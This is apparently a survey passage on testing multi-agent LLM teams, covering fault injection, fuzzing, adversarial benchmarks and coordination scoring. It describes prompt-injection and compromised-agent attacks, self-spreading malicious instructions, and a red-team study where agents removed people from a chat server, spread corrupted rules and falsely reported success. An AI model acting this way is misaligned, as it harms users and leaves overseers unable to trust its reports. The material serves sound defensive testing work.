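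The rest of the disagreement comes from the kind of fault. A second copy of coder A's file solves the problem if the first gets lost, but if coder A used the wrong unit, the copy contains the same mistake and the checker needs a version from somebody else. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence preserved the error, while fetching the information again from its source could remove it. A spare route therefore protects against a bad connection, but protecting against a bad worker requires a second worker who doesn't make the same mistakes.

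Performance fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation. One wrong line can break a program, while a translation with one poor phrase still gets most of the marks. The agents were better at catching errors that broke the code than errors that let it run but made it do the wrong thing. In one case, the other agents accepted faulty code because of a comment stating that someone had corrected the bug.

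Some teams did better with injected errors than without them. In one programming task, AutoInject placed a mistake below a line that was already wrong. The second agent noticed the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both. A message with more errors can also do less harm than one with fewer. In three of the systems, performance improved when the share of wrong lines in an affected message rose from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed that something was wrong. A tester who injects only obvious mistakes may therefore overestimate a team's robustness.

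*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) studies broken agents in terms of Byzantine fault tolerance, the ability of a group to agree on a correct result even if some members send arbitrary or contradictory messages. In its experiments, groups of language-model agents were more reliable than groups of traditional agents across several topologies. The paper also proposes giving more weight to messages from more confident agents, which helps only if those agents are usually right.

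### Resending, checking and asking again

Zhou and colleagues tried two repairs in a further 1,098 runs. The first resends lost messages and discards duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't. Without either repair, 106 runs failed. Resending alone rescued 67.9% of these, and checking alone rescued only the other 32.1%. With both repairs, every run succeeded under all five faults tested. The experimenters knew which faults to expect and built a repair for each, which makes this result less impressive. On the forum tasks, checking raised the success rate from 44.4% to 77.8% when parts of the evidence were missing, matching the rate in the clean runs.

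Even the flat teams benefited from checking. In a smaller test, they completed every task without it, but an agent accepted wrong evidence in 97.2% of the runs. The spare route still produced the right result, so a tester who looked only at success rates would not have known that the verifier was failing.

Neither repair works if no good copy is available. In sets of 18 sequential runs with corrupted evidence, the repairs rescued all 18 when the fault affected only the first handoff, and none when it also affected the replacement message. The flat teams still succeeded in all 18 of their runs through their direct link, until the experimenters corrupted that link too.

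Huang and colleagues tested two repairs for teams with faulty agents. The Challenger is an extra instruction that tells every agent to question what it receives, and the Inspector is an additional agent that reads and corrects all messages. On programming tasks, a linear team of three agents scored 76.2 without a faulty agent and 43.3 with one that AutoTransform had altered. With the faulty agent still present and both repairs in place, the team scored 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The Inspector adds a model call for each message it reads, so a fair comparison would give the unprotected team the same extra computation.

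### Bad plans, bad prompts and duplicate messages

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, with 15 types of fault. Eight arise inside an agent, such as an unworkable plan, memory loss, an invented fact or a wrong argument in a tool call. The other seven arise between agents or in their instructions, such as two roles merged into one, a contradictory task or a message sent to the wrong agents.

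The tester can introduce faults by editing a prompt before the run, rewriting an agent's output during the run, or changing where messages go and how often they arrive. Another language model writes the faults that require understanding the text. To create a contradictory task, for example, it might ask for a 10% discount on orders over $100 but cap the discount at $5.

The main measure is the robustness score, the number of tasks a team solves with the fault divided by the number it solves without it. Jia and colleagues also measured how often the team reacted to a fault, how often the reaction fixed it, and how often the run then succeeded. When a tool call went wrong, the teams reacted in at least 85% of cases and always fixed the call itself, but some runs still failed later.

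The ranges in the table cover the results with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT is a team of programmer agents that work one after another, and Table-Critic is a team that answers questions about tables and whose judge can send answers back for correction. Each evaluation used a single attempt per task, which can make a team look less robust than it is. If a team solves a task in half of its runs, it may by chance succeed in the clean run and fail in the faulty one, even if the fault did no harm, so the large differences in the table are more informative than the small ones.

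| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that cannot be carried out | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Ambiguous role | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Instruction to trust another agent blindly | 0% | 6–71% |
| Contradictory or vague task | up to 14% | 17–41% |
| Looping, duplicated or misdirected messages | over 93% | not tested |

Table-Critic's judge gives it a second chance to catch an error, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' findings. But the two systems did different work, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. The low scores for contradictory and vague tasks also shouldn't be judged too harshly, because a team that never received the real requirements can only guess them. Some agents noticed the task was vague but had no way to ask the user.

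GPT-5, the stronger model, did worse than DeepSeek-V3 in one important case. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust the answering agent without checking, and then put errors into that agent's reasoning. The team of agents kept 70.61% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.32% with GPT-5, because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more closely. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the answer anyway, a tendency that would make it less reliable with a good instruction. Testers should therefore test the prompts as well as the model.

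The high score for communication faults does not necessarily conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues, because Jia and colleagues repeated and misdirected messages but never deleted any. MetaGPT's ordinary program code cannot restore a lost message, but it discards duplicates and filters out messages that an agent has not subscribed to, so the models rarely had to deal with the faults that Jia and colleagues introduced.

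### Recording the trace while injecting the fault

To follow the effects of a fault, a tester needs a trace that marks exactly where the fault entered the system. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) present llmmas-otel, a tool for recording such traces, in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. The developer marks a few places in an existing system, such as the start of each phase, messages, tool calls and model calls. The tool records each as a "span", an entry with details such as which agent acted and in which phase.

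llmmas-otel can also inject faults at these marked places. It can delay, drop or shorten a message, simulate a missing software tool, or return a malformed model response. Each affected span keeps its normal position in the trace and carries a label naming the fault, which helps testers compare the clean and faulty runs. They must still make this comparison by hand, as the tool doesn't yet automate it.

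Seyedghorban and colleagues demonstrated the tool by injecting delays. They define amplification as the extra running time of the whole system divided by the injected delay. If a delay of one second makes a run three seconds longer, the amplification is 3. They ran 30 programming tasks five times per condition, first on a simple team of a planner and a coder and then on ChatDev, a larger team that designs, writes and tests software.

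| System and delayed step | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Simple team, model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Simple team, message | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev, model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev, message | 59.2 | 6.6 |

Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret the ChatDev results as showing that a small delay cascades through many later steps. That is possible, for instance if a delay causes timeouts and retries, but the evidence is weak. The means are several times the medians, so a few very slow runs account for much of the effect. The delayed message looks worse by the mean, but the delayed model call looks worse by the median. ChatDev's running time presumably varies even without a fault, and the results include no margin of error. Comparing two batches of fault-free runs in the same way would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

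### Fuzzing a team of agents

Fault injection tests only the faults that somebody has thought of. Fuzzing searches more widely by running a program many times with automatically varied inputs or settings and looking for failures. Coverage-guided fuzzing also records which parts of the program each run reaches, and favours variations that reach new parts.

Fuzzing is difficult to apply to agents. A conventional fuzzer can detect a crash, but a team of agents can produce the wrong report without crashing, and its developers have rarely written down precisely what it should do. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models both to specify the intended behaviour and to detect failures.

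FLARE starts from the application's source code. One model reads the agents' prompts, descriptions and settings, along with the rules of the software framework, and writes a specification of what each agent should do, how it should use its tools, how the agents depend on one another, and when the run should end. A second model lists each agent's possible behaviours and the orders in which the agents are allowed to act.

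These lists define two kinds of coverage. Coverage within agents is the share of listed behaviours that have occurred, and coverage between agents is the share of permitted orders that have occurred. One of the applications, ShortsMaker, produces videos with a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. If the voice actor and the designer may work in either order once the script is ready, there are two permitted orders. A test in which the voice actor always goes first therefore has 50% coverage between agents.

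FLARE then varies the settings. It can switch an agent to another model, change how randomly the model picks its words or, if the application lets agents speak freely, change the order in which the system lists them. It does not change the wording of each task, because a new task would need a new specification. A variation that increases coverage becomes more likely in later rounds. Afterwards, one model compares the logs with the specification and reports violations, and another checks the reports.

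Hui and colleagues tested 16 small open-source applications and found 56 failures in the agents' behaviour and 5 crashes. In ShortsMaker, the director should have ended the run after making the video but got stuck in a loop, because a setting did not allow any agent to speak twice in a row. In another application, an agent analysed property in Milan instead of Rome. Three other fuzzers found between two and six crashes each but none of the behavioural failures, which they were almost certain to miss because they had no specification to compare the logs with. The comparison supports using a specification, but it doesn't show that guiding the search by coverage found more failures.

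Most of the 56 failures were also not clearly caused by interaction between agents. Twenty-five were errors in an agent's own task and 16 were errors with tools, and a single agent could make both kinds. Eleven concerned the end of the run, and only four involved agents speaking out of order.

High coverage is weaker evidence than it appears. FLARE covered about 91% of the listed behaviours, and the best of the other fuzzers covered 90.1%. The lists include misbehaviour such as empty replies and pointless loops, and without these both methods reached 100%. The discount team could also reach full coverage and still charge the wrong price, because all four agents do their listed jobs in a permitted order. Coverage shows that the coders acted after the planner, but not whether they understood the plan the same way.

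The specification has a similar limit. Human reviewers found 61 of its 64 parts correct across the 16 applications, so FLARE read the prompts and code accurately. But if the prompts leave out something important, such as the unit of a discount, an accurate specification probably leaves it out too.

The results also depend on the model inside FLARE. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, FLARE reported 67 behavioural failures instead of 56, while coverage within agents fell from 91.4% to 81.6%. The newer model may be better at finding failures, or it may raise more false alarms. The reviewers checked the specifications, but Hui and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the failures. All 16 applications used the AutoGen framework and had at most about 550 lines of code, so it is still unclear how well the method works on larger systems.

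A system's owner can try to reproduce each reported failure and then fix it. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because FLARE can't report a failure that its specification doesn't cover. The number of failures also doesn't indicate how often they would occur in use, since the fuzzer deliberately seeks out unusual settings.

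## Testing with hostile and compromised agents

An attacker can choose where to cause a fault, whereas accidental faults happen at random. Suppose messages in the discount team can go wrong at 20 points, and the team can recover at all but one. A random fault would ruin one run in 20 on average, but an attacker who knows the weak point could ruin every run. An attacker who doesn't know it can keep trying until an attack works. Zhou and colleagues' flat teams usually survived the loss of an evidence handoff, but on some tasks every team that lost a request failed, so an attacker would target the requests.

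A fault test therefore estimates an average, while an adversarial test looks for the worst result that a particular attacker can cause. The result of an adversarial test means little without a description of that attacker.

### The threat model

A threat model defines what the attacker controls and knows, and what counts as harm. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on teams of agents, assumes an attacker who knows each agent's role and tools but not the details of the underlying model. The attacker wants either to derail a harmless task or to trigger a harmful action.

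| What the attacker controls | In the discount team |
|---|---|
| An input | Text in the shop's request, or in a web page that a coder reads |
| A message channel | The link from coder A to the checker |
| An agent | Coder A |
| A coalition | Coder A and the checker |

Each row calls for a different test. *SAIGuard* (2026) covers the message channel by altering normal messages between agents on their way. For coalitions, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses teams of six and compares one compromised agent with two that make matching false claims. A coalition can defeat a safeguard that works against either member alone, since an honest checker might catch coder A's sabotage but a compromised one will approve it. (Agents may also cooperate secretly without any outside attacker, which calls for the collusion audits in a later section.)

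### Attack success and useful work

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so it depends on what counts as success. In one test by Kavathekar and colleagues, two compromised agents had to work together, and the attack counted as a success only if both used a harmful tool. With GPT-4o in a team whose members took turns, both agents did so in 6% of cases, and at least one did in 48%.

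An attack's success rate can also be measured per agent or for the whole team. *INFA-Guard* (2026) reports both, and for most of its attacks it judges the team by a majority vote. If an attack misleads three agents out of seven, its success rate per agent is 43%, but the majority still gives the right answer. If it misleads four, the rate per agent rises to 57% and the team fails.

Testers also need to measure performance on harmless tasks, because a team that refuses every request is safe but useless. Kavathekar and colleagues calculate the share of the necessary tools that a team uses correctly when nobody is attacking it. This can overstate performance, because a team can call all the right tools and still write a bad report. They combine safety S and harmless performance P in one score, 2SP ÷ (S + P), which is lower than the average of the two when they differ. A team with 60 on both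 gets 60, while a team with 100 for safety and 20 for performance gets 33.

### When one compromised agent affects others

A compromised agent can pass a harmful instruction to other agents, which may pass it on. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) measures this spread with the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. A simple version is R = k × p, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader both follows the instruction and passes it on.

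Suppose each compromised agent passes a malicious instruction to four others. If 30% of them adopt it, each compromised agent produces an average of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 more, and the spread grows. After ten rounds, an average of about 32 agents have adopted the instruction, including the first. If only 20% adopt it, each produces an average of 0.8 more, and the spread dies out after an average of five agents have adopted the instruction.

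Individual outbreaks vary a lot around these averages. Even at an average of 1.2, there is a 24% chance that the first agent convinces nobody (0.7⁴). If the supply of new agents is unlimited and each decides independently, about 60% of outbreaks die out by chance. One attack that dies out is therefore very weak evidence that a system is below the threshold.

Results from a small team may not apply to a large one. On a forum where every agent reads every post, an instruction that 10% of readers adopt has a reproduction number (the average number of agents each compromised agent converts) of 0.4 among five agents and 2 among 21. It would die out in the smaller group but could spread through the larger one. Testing each kind of agent separately can also mislead. Suppose each compromised coder converts an average of 0.5 other coders and 0.8 checkers, and each compromised checker converts 0.5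 other checkers and 0.8 coders. The instruction would die out in a group of only coders or only checkers, but in a mixed group each compromised agent would convert an average of 1.3 others.

Whether an infection spreads also depends on how readily agents recover. An early model in *Agent Smith* (2024) pairs agents at random in each round and gives them a chance β of catching the infection from a carrier and a chance γ of recovering. A carrier has an opportunity to infect its partner only half of the time, so the infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Above that threshold, a larger population gives little protection, since in the model's calculation infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

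These formulas leave out repeated contacts and weaknesses that agents share, such as those that come from running on the same model. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends estimating the reproduction number for each deployment rather than taking it from a single-step benchmark. It also separates whether a path exists between two agents from how likely the receiver is to adopt the behaviour. An owner can remove links to reduce the number of paths, and make agents more resistant to reduce the chance of adoption.

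The result also depends on when it is measured. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) calculates separate reproduction numbers for agents infected in the first 15 time steps and in the next 15, because the number falls below 1 as uninfected agents run out. An average over the whole run would hide the fast early growth. A few agents also did most of the spreading, so a test that starts with a poor spreader may make the population look safer than it is.

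Testers should measure an attack's spread separately from its immediate harm. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-spreading attack on five models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that filtering could block the harmful action while the instruction continued to spread. Agents carrying the instruction could then become harmful later if their permissions changed. In some of these tests, the instruction travelled through more than four agents in a row on average. The experiment stopped at five, so it can't show how much further the instruction would have gone.

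### A benchmark of attacks on teams

*TAMAS* contains 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks. Kavathekar and colleagues built a team of four agents for each of five fields (news, education, finance, healthcare and law). For each team, they wrote ten cases of each of six types of attack. They ran the cases on ten models, from GPT-4 to the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

The table gives the ten models' average success rate in three topologies. In the first, an orchestrator assigns the work; in the second, the agents take turns in a fixed order; and in the third, each agent chooses which agent goes next.

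| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed turns | Free handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction added to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Request that falsely claims authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Harmful instruction in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent that gives false or useless results | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents that contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Two agents that work together on a harmful action | 4% | 13% | 3% |

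The top two rows mostly show that these models obeyed bad requests. A single agent might well have done the same, and there is no single-agent baseline to show whether working in a team made them more likely to obey. The third row is better evidence that topology matters, since the same kind of attack succeeded about twice as often without an orchestrator.

The lone hostile agent only had to make the task fail, while the pair in the last row both had to complete a harmful action, so the lower rows don't show that one hostile agent is more dangerous than two. The grading is also less certain for the lone agent and the contradicting pair. GPT-4o judged the results that tool records could not settle, and Kavathekar and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 140 logs. On a scale that combines false alarms and misses, agreement was 100% for both kinds of harmful instruction, but only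 80% for the lone agent and 75% for the contradicting pair.

The choice of framework made a large difference even when the model and the general topology stayed the same. Harmful instructions in the user's request succeeded in 92% of cases when GPT-4o agents took turns in AutoGen, and in 22% when they worked in sequence in CrewAI. Kavathekar and colleagues suggest that CrewAI teams are safer because they assign tasks to agents in advance. Each figure comes from 50 cases, enough to establish a gap this large but not a gap of a few percentage points. None of the ten models is current, and newer ones may resist these attacks better.

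The benchmark's combined safety score is harder to interpret. Refusals raise it, successful attacks lower it, and failed attempts at the harmful task lower it by less. The result is then rescaled to between 0 and 100. One CrewAI team built on Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score, 91.5, even though it followed 30% of the harmful instructions in tool outputs and failed in 40% of the cases with a lone hostile agent. On a fixed scale from the worst possible result to the best, the same outcomes would score about 49. The published score therefore seems to be relative to the other teams tested, and a high value may only mean that the others did worse.

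### Seven agents with up to six bad ones

Research on Byzantine faults examines how many faulty or dishonest members a group can tolerate. In the classical problem, where members can't sign their messages, a group can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two, but a group of three can't tolerate any. If member A gives C one order and B tells C that it received a different one from A, C can't tell whether A or B is lying.

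*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* reports results that appear to exceed this limit by a wide margin. Its experiments connected seven agents in several topologies, made between one and six of them "malicious", and measured the share of agents with the right answer before and after they exchanged messages. The table shows some results with six malicious agents. The last percentage column shows the share of questions that the group as a whole got right.

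| Task and topology | Agents right before | Agents right after | Group right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, all agents connected | 63% | 81% | 90% |
| Maths, chain | 63% | 69% | 70% |
| Safety questions, all agents connected | 27% | 74% | 80% |
| Safety questions, chain | 23% | 46% | 20% |
| Safety questions, star with a malicious centre | 23% | 34% | 10% |

But the malicious agents were not trying to do harm. They ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4o-mini used for the "honest" agents, and the listed prompts are simply requests for a helpful answer. In the first column, 63% of the answers to the maths questions were right before the discussion. If the six malicious agents out of seven had always been wrong, that figure could not have been higher than 14%. Even if the one honest agent never made a mistake, the malicious ones must have been right more than half of the time.

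The experiment is useful as a fault test with less capable agents. It suggests that agents can often recognise a better answer when they see one, and do so more reliably when everyone can talk to everyone. But the evidence is thin. Each task had only ten questions, chosen because strong models tended to answer them correctly and weak ones didn't. A score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

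The results are also consistent with the classical limit, which concerns a guarantee against every possible behaviour, including members who lie consistently, coordinate, and tell different agents different things. A group may withstand many milder faults even when far more than a third of its members are faulty. Maths questions are also easier than the classical problem because an agent can work out the answer itself. If the discount team has to agree on which of two equally plausible prices the shop ordered, no calculation will reveal which agent is lying.

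A second set of experiments gave more weight to confident agents. One version measured confidence from each model's internal activity. With every agent connected, the share of correct answers rose from 14% to 100%, although six of the seven agents were wrong at the start. But the six wrong agents were again weaker rather than hostile, and the method needs access to every model's internals, which an attacker would have no reason to allow. The other version asked agents how confident they were. On safety questions in a star network with a malicious agent at the centre, this reduced the share of correct answers from 17% to 4%. A hostile agent could make the results worse by always reporting complete confidence.

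### Attacking live agents

Benchmarks repeat a fixed list of attacks, while human testers can change their approach when an attack fails. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, persistent memory and access to shared chat servers. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

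One tester gained lasting influence over the rules an agent followed. The agent then tried to persuade other agents to shut down, removed people from the chat server, and sent the corrupted rules to another agent without being asked. In another case, an outsider told two agents to keep replying to each other, and they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. A tester looking only for leaks or wrong answers would miss this kind of harm.

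Contact between agents also sometimes helped. One agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. In a separate test, an agent refused to broadcast a message meant to spread harmful instructions to others, and resisted over 14 variations of another attack.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible, not how common they were. Eleven case studies can show that a failure is possible, but they can't support a claim such as "agents of this kind fail half of the time". Many of the cases involved one person and one agent, so not all of them are evidence of a multi-agent effect. Several times, agents reported success when the actual state of the system contradicted them, which is a practical reason to inspect files and accounts directly.

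### Weak attackers

Failed attacks are difficult to interpret. Several of the researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded in a separate conversation, where the agent had no record of its earlier suspicions. If the study had ended a little sooner, the agent would have appeared to resist impersonation.

An attack that works 20% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent tries. In *AgentWorm*, allowing up to three retries significantly raised the success rate for most of the models. A benchmark that tries each attack only once may therefore greatly underestimate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

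An attack may also fail because the attacker lacks skill. In the *TAMAS* tests with an orchestrator and two cooperating GPT-4o agents, the attack succeeded in 2% of cases and counted as a failed attempt in the other 98%, with no refusals by the team. The low success rate may reflect the attackers' lack of skill more than the team's defences, and a more capable model could be better at both the team's work and sabotage. Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an agent that relied only on persuasion, and it failed with every model and topology. They suggest that current agents resist persuasion fairly well, but an unpersuasive attacker would have produced the same result.

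Agents told to attack a group sometimes barely do so. In a preliminary experiment on democratic decisions, ten agents chose how to invest shared resources over 30 rounds, with help from unreliable market forecasts. They voted directly, elected representatives, or delegated their votes flexibly. The experimenters told some agents to reduce the group's resources while appearing reasonable, and varied the share of these hostile agents from 0% to 90%. The group's decisions broke down only when the hostile share was very high.

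The hostile agents had drifted towards cooperation despite their instructions, so this result is weaker evidence for democracy than it appears. If five out of ten agents are supposed to be hostile but each sabotages only one vote in five, the group faces an average of one hostile vote per round. A tester who reports that the group withstood an attack by half its members would then overstate the strength of the attack by a factor of five.

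Testers can avoid this mistake by measuring the attacker separately. In the voting experiment, they could count how many hostile votes favoured a bad investment, and compare the hostile agents with a simple program that always votes for the worst option. They could also run the attack on a group with no safeguards. If the attack fails there, its failure against a protected group is no evidence that the safeguards work.

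## Scoring coordination by results and cost

Agents can fail to coordinate even when nobody attacks them and every message arrives. To test for this, an evaluator can give each agent only part of the information, so that no agent can solve the task without the others. The evaluator then compares the team's results with the resources the agents used to communicate. For example, if ten agents each hold ten of a hundred numbers and must find the largest, an agent that never hears from the others has only a one-in-ten chance of holding it.

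### Four scores for one team

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks of this kind, most inspired by programming exercises. The tasks have three levels of difficulty, depending on how much the agents need to communicate.

| Level | Who needs to exchange data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Everyone sends a result to one agent | Finding the largest number |
| II | Each agent exchanges data with its neighbours | Running totals along a list |
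| III | Any agent may need data from any other | Sorting the whole list |

Liu and colleagues tested teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents on three open models (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B). The agents had no assigned roles and had to decide what to share and with whom. They communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. With one run per combination, there were 30 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 1,620 runs.

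The table shows the four scores for a team of N agents, with an invented example. In the example, six of ten agents answer correctly and the other four each get half their answer right. The team sends 45 messages and writes 60,000 tokens in 20 rounds.

| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate S | agents with the right answer ÷ N | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 |
| Partial correctness P | sum of the agents' quality scores (0 to 1) ÷ N | (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.8 |
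| Token consumption C | tokens written by all agents ÷ rounds | 60,000 ÷ 20 = 3,000 |
| Communication density D | messages sent ÷ N(N − 1) | 45 ÷ 90 = 0.5 |

Token consumption leaves out part of the cost because it counts only what agents write. An agent that receives 99 messages also has to read them, and providers charge for that too. The divisor is also ambiguous, because Liu and colleagues use the same symbol for the number of rounds executed and the fixed limit of 100 rounds. If it means the rounds executed, a team that takes twice as many rounds and writes the same number of tokens per round costs twice as much but gets the same score.

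Density is also easy to misread, because it can fall while each agent sends more messages. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. DeepSeek's density fell from 2.80 in teams of two to 0.14 in teams of 100, and Liu and colleagues conclude that agents interacted less just when they needed to interact more. But the number of messages sent per agent (density multiplied by N − 1) rose from 2.8 to about 14. Some tasks also need very few messages per pair. To find the largest number, 99 agents can each send one message to a collector and get one back, for a density of 0.02.

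### What the gap between the scores means

In the example, the gap P − S is 0.2. Liu and colleagues interpret this gap as the performance lost when agents combine information rather than when they exchange it. On Level I tasks, DeepSeek's partial correctness was 88.0% and its success rate was 62.0%. They conclude that the agents had nearly all the information they needed but failed to use it correctly.

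The scores alone don't support this inference. Suppose ten agents compute a moving average, in which each entry is the mean of one number and the two before it, and each agent holds four numbers. An agent needs its neighbour's numbers for its first two entries but not its last two, so it can score 0.5 without receiving any messages. An agent that received everything but miscalculated two entries also scores 0.5. Four agents of either kind produce the same gap of 0.2. On Level I, an answer close enough to the right one gets full marks for partial credit, so an agent that averages the data from only nine of the ten agents may get full marks despite missing a message.

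Liu and colleagues examined the logs of about 300 runs, of which 51% succeeded. In 37%, an agent submitted its answer before it had heard from enough of the others. One agent answered after hearing from only 28 of 100. In 29%, an agent had all the data but still got the answer wrong, as when one answered 619 instead of 620. In 30%, the agents gave different answers. A run can fall into more than one of these groups.

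Liu and colleagues count judging whether one has enough information as part of reasoning, so their broader claim partly holds. The distinction still matters to an owner because the two failures need different fixes. A simple program can block an answer until all the data have arrived, but it won't help an agent that adds up the data wrongly.

Planning may help too. When DeepSeek agents used direct messages, an extra round for discussing strategy raised their success rate from 39.9% to 47.2% on Level II and from 11.5% to 17.8% on Level III. Each combination was run only once, so gains of this size could partly be luck.

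### Relative coordination cost

To measure how much a team loses by having its information split up, Liu and colleagues define the relative coordination cost (RCC):

RCC = 1 − SR(N = k) ÷ SR(N = 1)

Here SR(N = k) is the success rate of a team of k agents, and SR(N = 1) is the success rate of one agent that receives all the data and answers without communicating. On Level III tasks with data for five agents, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 73.3% of the time alone and 22.0% as a team. The RCC is 1 − 22.0 ÷ 73.3 = 70%, so the team's success rate was 70% lower than the single agent's.

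The table gives the single agent's success rate, then the team's, with the RCC in brackets.

| Team size | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% → 82.0% (15%) | 90.0% → 62.0% (31%) | 80.0% → 41.0% (49%) |
| 10 | 76.7% → 51.3% (33%) | 73.3% → 22.0% (70%) | 60.0% → 9.0% (85%) |
| 20 | 63.3% → 48.0% (24%) | 36.7% → 14.0% (62%) | 43.3% → 7.0% (84%) |
| 50 | 33.3% → 18.0% (46%) | 30.0% → 6.0% (80%) | 26.7% → 0% (100%) |
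| 100 | 20.0% → 10.0% (50%) | 13.3% → 5.0% (62%) | 10.0% → 0% (100%) |

The single agent also does worse as the number of agents increases, because each added team member brings its own share of data and makes the whole problem larger. The RCC can therefore improve even when the team does worse. Between 10 and 20 agents on Level I, the team's success rate fell from 51.3% to 48.0%, yet the RCC improved from 33% to 24% because the single agent's rate dropped faster.

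The RCC measures only the harm done by splitting the information. Despite its name, it doesn't include tokens, time or money. It therefore isn't the same-budget comparison an owner needs when deciding whether to use a team. If all the data fit into one agent's context, the owner can avoid the split.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The single-agent rates are all multiples of one in 30, so 10.0% probably represents three successes in 30. The two-agent rates average about 62% across the three levels, but Liu and colleagues report an average of 34.4% for the same model and team size elsewhere and do not explain the difference.

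The general pattern is more reliable, because it also appears in the other models' results. DeepSeek did best, with an average success rate of 36.9%, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3. In teams of two, DeepSeek succeeded 85.0% of the time on Level I and 36.2% on Level III. In teams of 100, these rates fell to 40.6% and zero. Liu and colleagues tested only open models from 2025, so stronger models may do much better.

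One result suggests that the obvious remedy, a coordinator, can fail. On Level III, no run succeeded when one agent received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages, whereas 33.3% of the other runs succeeded. Liu and colleagues think the central agent was overwhelmed. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that large teams are more likely both to fail and to develop a central agent.

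### When a team beats one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of agents with single agents given the same prompts, tools and computing budget. (This is a different Kim from the one whose study found that models make the same mistakes.) They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five architectures on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

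The table shows the average result on each benchmark for one agent and for the best of the four team architectures.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (questions for a financial analyst) | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research on the web) | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% |
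| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Teams clearly outperformed a single agent only at finance. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results also overstates their performance, so the gains of a few points may be due to chance. Averaged over all the benchmarks and architectures, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent.

The traces help explain the two extremes. In the finance tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and often didn't search widely enough. In PlanCraft, making a diorite wall takes a single agent three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. The first two jobs added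 almost nothing, since the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, but the agents still had to discuss them.

Kim and colleagues also claim that teams stop helping once one agent alone succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain. The table fits this rule except on WorkBench. The rule also matched the results for 94% of model-benchmark combinations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

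The statistical support for this claim is weaker than the researchers suggest. It depends on an interaction in their regression between a single agent's success rate and the number of agents. When they accounted for all 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks, the interaction's p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. They cite another term that stayed significant as confirmation, but it only shows that systems do better on tasks where a single agent already does well. The 45% threshold is a reasonable rule of thumb, but someone with a particular task can learn more by testing both a single agent and a team on it.

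### How errors multiply

The next table compares the architectures across all six benchmarks. A turn is one step of reasoning and response. The last column, calculated from the success rates, shows each architecture's failure rate divided by a single agent's.

| Architecture | Success rate | Turns | Error amplification in the trace | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
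| Independent: agents work separately | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised: agents debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised: an orchestrator directs the others | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid: an orchestrator plus direct messages | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

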